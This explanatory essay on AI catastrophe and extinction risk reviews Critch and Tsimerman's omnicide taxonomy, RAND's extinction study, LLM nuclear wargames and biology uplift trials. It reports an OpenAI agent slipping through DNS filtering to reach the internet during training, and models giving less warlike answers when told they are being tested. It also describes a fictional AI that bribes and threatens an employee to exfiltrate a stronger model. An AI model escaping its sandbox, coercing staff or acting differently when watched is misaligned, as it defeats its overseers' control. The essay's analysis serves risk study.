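Hendrycks and colleagues point out that some organisations run aircraft carriers and air traffic control without catastrophes, so disaster is not inevitable. They advise expecting accidents and stopping them from growing.

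### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI had an accident of this kind in September 2026. That summer, after its AI carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks, tightened the barriers between its research systems and the internet, and extended its monitoring. It said the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored.

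About a month later an agent reached the live internet anyway. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in a training run was supposed to use a stored copy of the web for a search task. It found a gap in the filtering of the domain name system, which translates web addresses into numerical ones, and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's safety case, its argument for why the training was safe, had assumed that the model could not get online.

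The company stopped the run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. On 23 October it announced that it had resumed. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company had first tightened its controls and barred internet access during the training of its most advanced models.

This incident fits Perrow's account in that an organisation that was trying to be careful, and had just spent a lot on security, overlooked a gap. But unlike the valve at Three Mile Island, the agent found a way around a restriction. The incident belongs under both organisational failure and rogue AI, so an analyst can't treat the four causes as separate categories and add up their risks.

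Anthropic slowed down without an accident prompting it. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

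OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down voluntarily in 2026, even though this put them at some disadvantage. Their decisions count against the strongest version of the race argument. In 2023 Hendrycks and colleagues had written that the safety values of many employees at the two companies "do not stand a chance against evolutionary pressures", by which they meant competition.

OpenAI's pauses are weaker evidence than Anthropic's delay, because they followed incidents that could have seriously damaged the company. In the two-company example, even a selfish developer does the safety work if its own expected loss is large enough. Anthropic's delay is harder to explain by self-interest, although better security also protects the company's most valuable property from theft.

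The delay may not have slowed AI progress much. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). A small effect makes sense if other developers carry on and Anthropic continues its smaller-scale research. But the delay was meant to make the next model safer, and the estimate doesn't measure that.

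The refusal of companies and governments to halt or slow AI development is better evidence for the race argument. According to Lifland, Amodei still considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that President Trump ruled out "putting on brakes" to preserve the US lead over China. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than that lead, and so would probably require an international agreement.

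The companies also want their rivals to be bound by the same rules. Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with other developers, though agreement might be difficult. On 30 November OpenAI proposed shared safety standards. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI reasoned that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors.

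Competition seems to have limited how long developers hold back, but it hasn't stopped them from doing so. OpenAI announced that it had resumed training less than five weeks after the September incident, and Anthropic planned for a delay of at least six weeks. Neither company has tried a pause long enough to lose its place among the leaders, which would be a much harder test of its willingness to hold back.

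### From carelessness to an existential catastrophe

Even if competition and complexity make developers careless, it doesn't follow that carelessness could end humanity. The Pinto, Challenger and Chernobyl disasters were terrible, but humanity recovered from each. The overview's story about weak safety culture ends with a theft of secrets, without explaining how the thieves would use them to kill everyone or make recovery impossible.

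Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the causes reinforce one another. For example, a company in a race might spend less on information security, and thieves could then steal a model and use it in an attack. On this view, races and accidents are mainly risk factors, which make an existential catastrophe more likely without directly causing it.

This is a good reply, but it works only if another pathway can lead to an existential catastrophe. Suppose terrorists with a stolen model had a one in a thousand chance of causing one. If a race raised the chance of such a theft from 10% to 30%, the risk from this pathway would rise from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. If the terrorists had no chance of causing an existential catastrophe, this risk would be zero with or without a race.

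The autonomous economy is an exception, because there the race leads to permanent disempowerment without terrorism or a war. Companies replace their workers with AI to keep up with competitors, people lose the skills to run things themselves, and eventually they can't take back control. But this scenario assumes AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, so it is much less useful as an argument about systems like those of 2023. A flash war could happen with far less capable AI, but how much it threatens humanity's survival depends on what a nuclear war would do to the survivors.

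## Critch and Tsimerman's five ways AI could lead to the killing of nearly everyone

The Center for AI Safety's four causes of catastrophe overlap and may not cover every case. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) avoids both problems by sorting cases with a few questions about intent. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, wrote the taxonomy for people who ask how AI could cause human extinction.

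Critch and Tsimerman cover only omnicide, which they define as the killing of all or almost all humans. They first ask whether the deaths resulted from anyone's intent to kill. If not, the omnicide is unintentional. If so, they ask whether a state, an institution such as a company, a few individuals or an AI system had that intent.

These five categories cover every case. The deaths are either intended or unintended, and any intent to kill is either human or an AI system's. People who kill act for a state, for some other organisation or on their own.

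A case can fit more than one category. For example, a government and the AI that runs its army might both want to wipe out an enemy. Critch and Tsimerman therefore go through the categories in order (unintentional, states, institutions, individuals, AI) and put each case in the first one it fits, so this example goes under states.

The rule stops the categories from overlapping, but it means that an AI system's intent counts only if no human intent lay behind the deaths. The AI category could therefore look small even if hostile AI systems played a part in most cases. Critch and Tsimerman also define "intentional" broadly, borrowing a principle from homicide law under which someone who tries to murder one person and kills another is still a murderer. If a government starts a war to defeat one enemy and nearly everyone dies, the omnicide counts as intentional, even though the dead include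 the government's own citizens.

### An earlier tree based on accountability

Critch had already built a similar tree with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Their paper *TASRA* (2023) sorts harms to whole societies, including harms far smaller than extinction, by who is accountable for the AI. They go through five questions in order and stop at the first "no".

| Question | Type of risk if the answer is no |
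|---|---|
| Is one group, such as a company or an army, mainly accountable for creating the AI? | Diffusion of responsibility |
| Did its creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | Bigger than expected |
| Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | Worse than expected |
| Did they intend it to harm anyone? | Wilful indifference |
| Were they acting mainly for a state? | Criminal weaponisation (if yes, state weaponisation) |

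The method comes from fault tree analysis, in which safety engineers start from a failure they want to avoid and divide its possible causes until the branches cover every case. Critch and Russell argue that a complete taxonomy is useful only if it also reveals new risks or suggests helpful interventions. Sorting disasters by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month, for example, would cover every case but do neither.

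TASRA meets this standard best in its treatment of diffusion of responsibility. Critch and Russell imagine a "production web" of automated companies in mining, construction, transport and manufacturing that trade with one another until they no longer need people. Each company pursues something like profit and market share, and together they use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people depend on. An analyst who started from the intentions of the AI's creator would probably miss this danger, because the web has no single creator.

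However, TASRA's questions are all about the people who make AI, so an AI system that turned on well-meaning creators might fall into the same category, "worse than expected", as an e-mail assistant that makes its users anxious. Critch and Tsimerman correct this by giving an AI system's own intent a separate category.

### Five stories and what they assume

Critch and Tsimerman illustrate each category with a story, which they present as a possibility and not as a prediction.

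In the unintentional case, humanoid robots become common from 2027 and people start to see them as friends. Some countries give robots legal rights, and robots soon do nearly all the work and outnumber people as voters and customers. Solar panels then become more profitable than crops, and most people, having lost their economic importance, starve. The analysis of gradual disempowerment examines this loss of economic importance in depth.

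In the story about states, automation lets countries produce most of what they need at home, so they trade less and lose less by going to war. They guard their borders with tens of millions of drones that retaliate automatically. One violation sets off a chain of counterattacks that grows into a world war.

In the story about institutions, companies and governments go to war. By 2029 robotics companies own robots that can mine, manufacture and build more robots without outside help. One company attacks a foreign country without permission, its own government sends in the military, and similar conflicts break out around the world. Another company then releases deadly pathogens, hoping to bargain with its private vaccine. The bargaining fails, and most people die within months.

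In the story about individuals, anyone can cheaply simulate the real world. People commit atrocities in simulations for entertainment, and more people come to want to destroy humanity. Terrorists and their AI systems rehearse a worldwide attack until they have solved every problem, then carry it out.

The last story involves artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that is superhuman at all essential economic work. A taboo keeps AGI inside closed facilities. But a less capable AI that produces content for a social media company has learned a human-like desire to survive. It bribes and frightens an employee into handing over a copy of an AGI, which takes over the internet and many of the world's robots. After a war, the survivors live comfortably under AI rule until the AI systems harvest them for building materials and fuel.

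These stories depend on different mixtures of better AI and wider deployment.

| Story | Needs better AI | Needs wider deployment or permission |
|---|---|---|
| Robot economy | Robots that do almost every job better than people | Legal rights and political office for robots |
| War between states | Industries that run with little human labour; AI that coordinates millions of drones | Orders to retaliate without human approval |
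| War between companies and governments | Robots that can supply and reproduce themselves; robots that can run a weapons laboratory | Armed private fleets |
| Terrorists | Simulations accurate enough to rehearse a global attack | Public access to them |
| AI takeover | AI that is superhuman at all essential economic work | AI-run companies; robots that an AI can take over online |

Some of the dates are already wrong. In the story about companies and governments, AI companies automate most of their AI research in 2025. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents still completed fewer than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The delay shows that Critch and Tsimerman were too confident about the pace, at least in this case, but it doesn't refute the story.

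The AI takeover scenario requires something close to superintelligence, so it doesn't help much in judging weaker systems. The terrorists' simulator would also have to be very capable, because it would need to predict how governments, doctors and ordinary people would respond to an attack that has never happened. The terrorists couldn't discover its mistakes until they carried out the attack.

The scenario of war between states is the best test of whether AI short of superintelligence could lead to omnicide. Its later stages require advanced robotics, but triggering the war takes little more than a sensor and a simple program, as in the Center for AI Safety's flash war scenario.

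### How automated retaliation could start a war

Critch and Tsimerman's war scenario begins with rules that look defensive. Suppose country A programs its drones to shoot down any aircraft within 20 kilometres of its border. A patrol drone from country B strays inside that zone, and A's drones shoot it down. B has programmed its drones to destroy any base that launches an attack, so they bomb the base. The bombing triggers another of A's rules, and A's drones strike B's command centres. The two countries are now at war, although neither government decided to start one.

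Whether the fighting grows or dies out depends on how large each reply is compared with the attack it answers. If every reply is *k* times as large as the attack before it, then after *n* replies

size of the latest attack = size of the first attack × *k*ⁿ

With *k* = 1.5, the tenth reply is about 58 times as large as the first attack, while with *k* = 0.8 it is about a tenth as large. Critch and Tsimerman assume that the automated counterattacks are too strong, so *k* is above 1. Governments could prevent the escalation by programming weaker replies, but in the story their leaders do the opposite and tighten the rules during negotiations to look tough.

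The leaders then find it hard to back down. Changing the orders of millions of drones in the middle of a battle is difficult, and voters would see it as weakness. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automation can make a nuclear threat more credible because it reduces human control. If so, a government that automates its threats to make them believable may also have a reason to make them hard to cancel.

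Not every country needs to take that risk. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the effect of AI on stability depends fundamentally on second-strike capabilities, meaning weapons that can survive an attack and be used to retaliate. A government that is sure its submarines would survive can wait an hour to find out what happened, while one that expects to lose its weapons in the first few minutes is more likely to let machines decide.

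The step from a sudden war to the death of nearly everyone is much harder to believe. Machines could start a war in minutes, but drones would need far longer to kill billions of people, and every government would have to fail to stop its own forces throughout that time. The drones would also need electricity, spare parts and ammunition. Critch and Tsimerman's highly automated industries could perhaps supply these even as people died. Without such industries, the war would probably run out of supplies before it killed nearly everyone, unless it turned nuclear. RAND's test addresses whether a nuclear war could kill everyone.

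### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can't test this war directly, but they have tested how language models behave as national leaders. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 crisis games between two nuclear-armed countries. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only the side whose choice was replaced knew this had happened.

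The models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for limited use on a battlefield, in 95% of the games. They could choose from eight concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, but none ever chose one, even when losing. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. These games closely resemble the war in Critch and Tsimerman's story, in which each side answers force with force and nobody backs down.

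Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, once by choice and twice because an accident escalated GPT-5.2's action. The accidents were so dangerous because GPT-5.2 had already chosen a large nuclear campaign or a final nuclear warning, which left it one small step from all-out war.

However, the games put the models under a lot of pressure. Some scenarios had a deadline, after which the side that was behind would lose. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The countries were fictional, and Payne acknowledges that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions.

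Models look more restrained when they make a single decision. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to advise real countries in 76 crises. The models chose between no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, and a threat or use of nuclear force. Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers, but nuclear threats in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

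Part of the difference between the two studies is arithmetic. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two decisions in each. If each decision independently had a 2% chance of being nuclear use, the chance of at least one in a game would be

1 − 0.98³² ≈ 48%

That is about half of what Payne found. The rest probably comes from the pressure of his scenarios, an opponent that hits back, and differences between the models. But even a model that rarely recommends a nuclear attack could be dangerous if people consulted it throughout a long crisis and followed its advice every time.

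Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times, and the five answers were identical for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear threat or attack in some runs but not in others. An enemy can learn where a fixed red line is and stay behind it, but can't do this if the response changes from one run to the next.

Better instructions may make language models less likely to escalate conflicts. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) adapted a wargame that Rivera and colleagues had used to test five models, all of which escalated. Elbaum and Panter had one small model, Mistral-7B, play eight countries over 14 simulated days. Reducing the randomness of its answers cut its average escalation score by 48%, and telling it to consider de-escalation cut the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear attacks. They conclude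 that calls to restrict off-the-shelf models in national security are premature.

Their result shows that users can partly control aggression, at least in this model. It is less reassuring about Critch and Tsimerman's story, in which the users are leaders who want to look tough and could ask the model to be aggressive rather than calm.

Tests may also make models look safer than they are. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a war. The average was 20.7, but it fell to 7.3 when he added a sentence telling the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values. Every model's average fell. As Chupilkin says, this doesn't prove that the models were deceiving anyone, but it means that a low score in an obvious safety test is weak evidence about how a model would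 behave in a real crisis.

### Military automation and the UN talks of 2026

The simulations tested language models, not the software that controls drones, so they provide little evidence about how close armies are to automated retaliation. The United States is expanding its use of autonomous systems. Trevithick (2026), in *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*, reports that a new command will develop autonomous and robotic capabilities across the armed services from late 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon has since set deadlines for establishing the command. Neither plan shows that the United States intends to let drones start a counterattack without human approval.

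A treaty could require that approval, giving people a chance to break the chain after the first shot. Countries discussed binding rules on autonomous weapons at a UN conference in Geneva in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, more than 100 countries wanted a new law, and seven of them led a push to negotiate a treaty within a year. But all 128 parties to the convention had to agree, and after Russia objected, they settled for developing an instrument that may not be legally binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to both American and Russian opposition.

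The consensus rule gives a veto to the countries with the most to gain from autonomous weapons. Even with a treaty, inspectors would struggle to check compliance, since a government could switch from human approval to automatic retaliation by changing its software. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that no current method can verify whether an advanced model's military decisions would lead to catastrophic escalation.

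Countries have been more cautious about nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use them. These promises make an automated nuclear war less likely, but they don't cover the conventional drones that start the war in Critch and Tsimerman's story.

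### What a complete list of killings leaves out

Critch and Tsimerman exclude extinction through infertility or falling birth rates, because killing is more abrupt and so arguably more urgent to prevent. The tree also has no branch for permanent disempowerment, which is how their AI takeover story would have ended if the AI systems had let the survivors live.

On the other hand, the tree includes some disasters that might not be existential. If AI led to the deaths of 99.9% of a population of eight billion, eight million people would remain. That would count as omnicide under Critch and Tsimerman's definition, but the survivors might be able to rebuild.

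The biggest omission is the likelihood of each kind of omnicide, which a set of categories doesn't provide. Critch and Tsimerman call it a tautology that humanity's survival requires preventing all five kinds, but that tautology doesn't help a government decide where to spend its money.

The stories can't fill that gap. Details make a story easier to imagine, but each detail that has to come true makes it less likely. Showing that a story is far-fetched doesn't rule out its category either, since a state could intentionally cause an omnicide without drones.

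The tree does show that making AI obedient would not be enough. Obedience would stop AI systems from killing people on their own initiative, but it would not stop governments, companies or terrorists from ordering them to, and it could make AI more useful to all three. The tree also includes a war between companies and governments, which is not among the Center for AI Safety's five stories. By Critch and Russell's standard, the tree is fairly good at revealing risks but worse at suggesting interventions. This is partly by choice. Critch and Tsimerman leave out solutions because any power to prevent omnicide has to lie with someone, and they did not want to argue about who that should be.

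## RAND's test of whether AI could kill every human

Critch and Tsimerman's tree covers who might intend to kill nearly everyone, but not whether anyone could do it. Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon studied that question at RAND, an American research organisation best known for its work on nuclear strategy, and published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Vermeer's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) explains the findings to general readers.

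The team tried to disprove a hypothesis: that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They expected it to hold because people are so numerous, adaptable and widely scattered. They left aside whether an AI system would try to kill everyone and asked only whether it could succeed. (Carlsmith's analysis covers whether AI would seek power in the first place.)

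They also counted only literal extinction, so neither an irreversible collapse nor permanent disempowerment would have disproved the hypothesis.

The word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis easier to defend, because a scenario in which AI might kill everyone doesn't disprove it. The hypothesis also covers every possible scenario, while the team examined three means of killing: nuclear weapons, pathogens and changes to the climate. Finding a scenario in which one of these would conclusively kill everyone would have disproved the hypothesis, but not finding one could not have proved it, because other means might still work.

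The team gave no probability of extinction. Vermeer doubts that such forecasts, which often put the risk from AI by 2100 between 0% and 10%, are much use to policymakers. The team worked backwards from extinction to what an AI system would need to cause it, rather than starting from a particular level of AI capability, so their findings can help in judging systems well below superintelligence.

### AI as an amplifier of other risks

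Lathrop and Moon had already contributed to *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a much broader RAND assessment for the US Department of Homeland Security. It compared AI with five other hazards: asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. AI stood out because it has no physical force of its own. According to the assessment, it mainly makes other dangers worse, for example by giving a false warning of a nuclear attack or helping someone design a pathogen.

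Willis and colleagues thought that existing and near-future AI could cause disruptions without being superintelligent. Whether a disruption grew into a global catastrophe would depend mostly on how fragile and interconnected the affected systems were. But they found "inadequate evidence" that AI would lead to a global catastrophe in the period they considered, and no compelling evidence that an AI takeover could happen within 30 years.

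These findings are less reassuring than they sound, because Willis and colleagues also reported little evidence of any kind about the likelihood or consequences of AI risk. They called the risk "deeply uncertain", meaning that experts can't agree on which models or probabilities to use. A lack of evidence doesn't show that a danger is small if hardly anyone has gathered any. The 30-year claim also looks bold at the end of 2026, now that AI agents have got around their developers' restrictions, although none has come close to a takeover.

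### Nuclear weapons

The RAND team considered the worst case for nuclear weapons, in which an AI system somehow launches all of the more than 12,000 warheads held by nine countries, or about one for every 680,000 people. A warhead over a large city could kill more than that, but billions of people live in smaller towns and villages. Vermeer concludes that people are too numerous and dispersed for the explosions to reach them all.

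The survivors would face fallout and a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and crops fail. Vermeer reports that the world has too few warheads to contaminate all its usable farmland. Even if the AI aimed at the places with the most fuel to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. The team therefore expects some people would survive and could repopulate the planet.

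The asteroid comparison is weaker evidence than it may seem, because less ash than the asteroid produced could be enough to kill every human. In *Extinction of the human species*, a peer-reviewed survey of possible causes, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) notes that scholars disagree about whether people would survive an impact of that size. Climate modellers disagree about nuclear winter too. One group estimates that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, while another expects much less soot and a milder outcome.

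Even five billion deaths would leave about three billion survivors. ÓhÉigeartaigh agrees with the RAND team that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. Willis and colleagues were less sure, and their summary table allows for extinction through severe ecological damage. On balance, the automated wars described by the Center for AI Safety and by Critch and Tsimerman would probably not kill everyone, but such wars might still cause an irreversible collapse, which the RAND team did not test for.

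### Pathogens and the people they don't reach

A pandemic has to kill an extraordinary share of humanity to cause extinction. The number of survivors depends on how many people catch the disease and how many of those die:

survivors = population × (1 − share infected × share of the infected who die)

Suppose that all 8.2 billion people catch a disease that kills 99.99% of them. One person in 10,000 survives, so

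8,200,000,000 × 0.0001 = 820,000 survivors

Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could be enough to revive the species. The disease would have to kill about 99.99994% of humanity to leave only 5,000 people alive.

The 820,000 survivors would be spread thinly, with about five in a town of 50,000, and some would die without food or medical care. But the figure assumes that everyone catches the disease. If just 0.1% of people avoided infection, 8.2 million would survive even a disease that killed everyone who caught it. Many of them would live in intact communities, such as those on remote islands, with their families, tools and skills.

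People's ability to isolate themselves therefore matters more than how lethal a pathogen is. The RAND team thinks someone could probably design pathogens that kill nearly everyone they infect, and that AI could help spread them quickly. But groups of people would hear about the pandemic and cut themselves off. To kill everyone, an AI system would have to find and kill those groups while the workers who kept its power stations and data centres running were dying.

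The team couldn't determine whether this is a likely route to extinction. They write, "We cannot rule out the possibility" (quoted in The Sociable, *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, 2025).

Other experts are just as divided. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one pair of researchers who call extinction by an engineered pathogen extremely unlikely, and the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk as high as 1 in 30 over the next century. He notes that critics consider Ord's estimate too high. The nearest historical precedent is the arrival of European diseases in the Americas, which killed an estimated 90% of the indigenous population. Many people survived, but nobody had designed those diseases to kill as many as possible.

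### Gases far stronger than carbon dioxide

Ordinary climate change does not meet RAND's test of being able to kill every human. Vermeer expects that some people would find somewhere to live, if necessary near the poles, however much carbon dioxide people or AI systems released. Other scholars are less confident that anyone has studied the worst cases properly, but ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that two prominent analyses also rate the direct risk of extinction as very low.

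Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer reports that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic the world makes in a year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. According to The Sociable, the team calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis".

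RAND stops short of saying that this finding disproves the hypothesis, because it isn't clear what AI would contribute. A country with a large chemical industry might be able to do the same thing without AI. The finding is therefore weak evidence about the risk from AI, although it is alarming evidence of what human industry could do.

Secrecy would also be very difficult. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported unexpected emissions of only about 13,000 tonnes a year of a banned industrial gas. Making a few hundred million tonnes of a stronger gas over 20 years would release at least 100,000 tonnes a year if just 1% leaked. Someone would probably notice, and governments would have time to find the factories.

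The RAND team mostly considers each means separately but accepts that a capable attacker might combine them. A pandemic wouldn't have to kill as many people if a second attack followed, and the survivors of any catastrophe would be more vulnerable to the next one. ÓhÉigeartaigh makes a similar point about catastrophes that trigger one another, but still thinks total extinction would be very hard to cause.

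### Four things an AI system would need

Vermeer lists four requirements for an AI system to cause human extinction and concludes that a system would fail unless it met all four. Two of the requirements depend mainly on deployment.

| Requirement | Type of assumption | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The aim of causing extinction | Neither capability nor deployment | The system's goals, or the goals of the people it serves |
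| Control of key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants | Mainly deployment | What people connect the system to, and how well it can break into the rest |
| Human help and concealment | Mainly capability | How well it can persuade and deceive people, and how closely they watch it |
| Survival without human upkeep | Mainly deployment | Whether robots and automated industry can keep its hardware and power supply running |

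Whether an AI meets these requirements depends on more than its intelligence. A brilliant system in a sealed laboratory would meet neither deployment requirement unless it could first persuade someone to release it or hack its way out, while a less capable system that already ran factories, power stations and repair robots would meet both from the start. Keeping AI away from dangerous machinery therefore reduces the risk even if nobody knows exactly how capable the AI is.

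The hardest requirement for an AI to meet today is probably surviving without people. Data centres need electricity, cooling and replacement parts, and many people work to supply them. Emergency generators might keep some data centres running for a while, but the AI could need years to hunt down every isolated community.

This may get easier as robots spread. In a separate paper on robotics, RAND warns that a single software update could give a hostile AI system physical bodies in the form of millions of robots. RAND also expects the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings, as long as their owners follow good security practice.

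Vermeer says none of the RAND scenarios could happen by accident, because each requires deliberate and sustained effort. But he thinks someone could build an AI system with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to. Developers are already making systems more autonomous, and have seen that AI can scheme and deceive.

The list assumes, however, that the AI system itself is trying to cause extinction. People who want the same result can supply the aim, operate the equipment and keep the computers running. Such people are rare, but ÓhÉigeartaigh gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that hoped to kill everyone except its several thousand members. A group like that might need AI only for knowledge it lacks.

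### How much AI helps novices in biology

Uplift is the ability to do harm that a person gains from AI beyond what other tools already give. Researchers have measured it in biology with controlled trials, which are the best available evidence on one part of the pathogen scenario.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. Both could use the internet, but only one could use the leading AI models of mid-2025, with some of their safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together represent the steps of producing a virus.

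AI didn't help participants finish the three central tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant in the full sample. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group.

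The trial can't rule out a substantial effect because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they calculate that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they later pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times, which would mean AI makes success less likely, to 2.62 times.

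AI also helped people get further before they failed. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Someone with months instead of weeks might turn that progress into success. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work, which made the tasks easier than a real attempt.

People gain much more from AI when the work is on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also outperformed experts without AI on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores.

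The models often did better alone than novices did with their help, which means many novices weren't getting the most out of them. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The study had only 57 participants, and they knew which group they were in. But the gap is large enough that these problems are unlikely to explain all of it.

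The two trials show that answering questions about biology is a poor guide to success in a laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, similarly describes the evidence as mixed and suggests that AI helps more with digital analysis than with physical work. It adds that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices because they can ask better questions and spot bad answers. Trials with novices could therefore miss the users who gain most.

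The weak laboratory results have two possible explanations. The main obstacle may have been a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn by doing, in which case better models might not help much. Or the models may have given bad advice, which better models would fix.

The second explanation has gained support. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports an analysis by RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, of the participants' conversations. The mid-2025 models often gave incorrect advice, and models from 2026 are more accurate. Repeating the trial with current models could produce a different result, although novices may still be unable to follow more accurate advice.

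*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), an earlier SecureBio article, goes further, arguing that biosecurity experts rely too heavily on attackers' lack of laboratory experience. Jia, Bostock and Mak base this on about 60 years of combined experience, not on an experiment. The trial offers mixed evidence for their argument. More than half of the novices managed to grow cells even without AI, but about 94% of the participants failed to finish the whole sequence.

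AI developers run their own tests, but these are usually smaller. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic found notable uplift in trials of Claude Opus 4, which contributed to its decision to release the model under stricter safety measures. Earlier trials of this kind often had eight to ten participants.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar trial in which novices wrote plans for reconstructing a virus that could be used as a weapon, but did no laboratory work. The results were not statistically significant, and the company treats them as only one piece of evidence. Reflection compared Beam with Kimi K3, an existing rival model, rather than with the internet alone. This comparison can show whether releasing Beam adds to the danger, but not how dangerous either model is. If every developer used the most capable existing model as its baseline, the total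 danger could grow a little with each release without any single release looking serious.

Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for biological research that Anthropic considered risky enough to block. Because the users were scientists, trials with novices provide little evidence of how much AI helped them.

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 therefore suggests that a deliberate pandemic is somewhat more likely than RAND's 2024 assessment indicated, but it hardly bears on extinction, because none of the trials measured anything that would help an attacker reach isolated survivors. In the equation from Sienicki and Sienicki, uplift raises P(C), the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe. A later RAND report describes AI-enabled biological weapons as a potentially catastrophic but manageable risk and proposes nine ways to reduce it, according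 to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

### Why control may matter more than killing

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that works on threats to humanity's survival, published a critique soon after the RAND study. The non-profit objects that the RAND team gave no reason why an advanced AI system would limit itself to three means. It argues that the team members were trying to predict the plans of something far more intelligent than themselves.

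This is a fair criticism of any claim to have covered every scenario. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks that technologies nobody has developed yet could plausibly be the greatest direct risk of extinction, and no study can test those. But the main obstacles the RAND team found also apply to other ways of killing people. Any weapon has to reach people on islands, in deserts and near the poles, and the Observatory doesn't name one that would. The objection is also weaker for AI short of superintelligence, which is less likely to invent a new way to kill.

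The Observatory's main objection is that an AI system could take control without killing many people. It gives the example of Rotterdam, which German aircraft bombed in May 1940. The Netherlands then surrendered. By the Observatory's figures, 1,150 people had died in a country of 9 million:

1,150 ÷ 9,000,000 ≈ 0.013%

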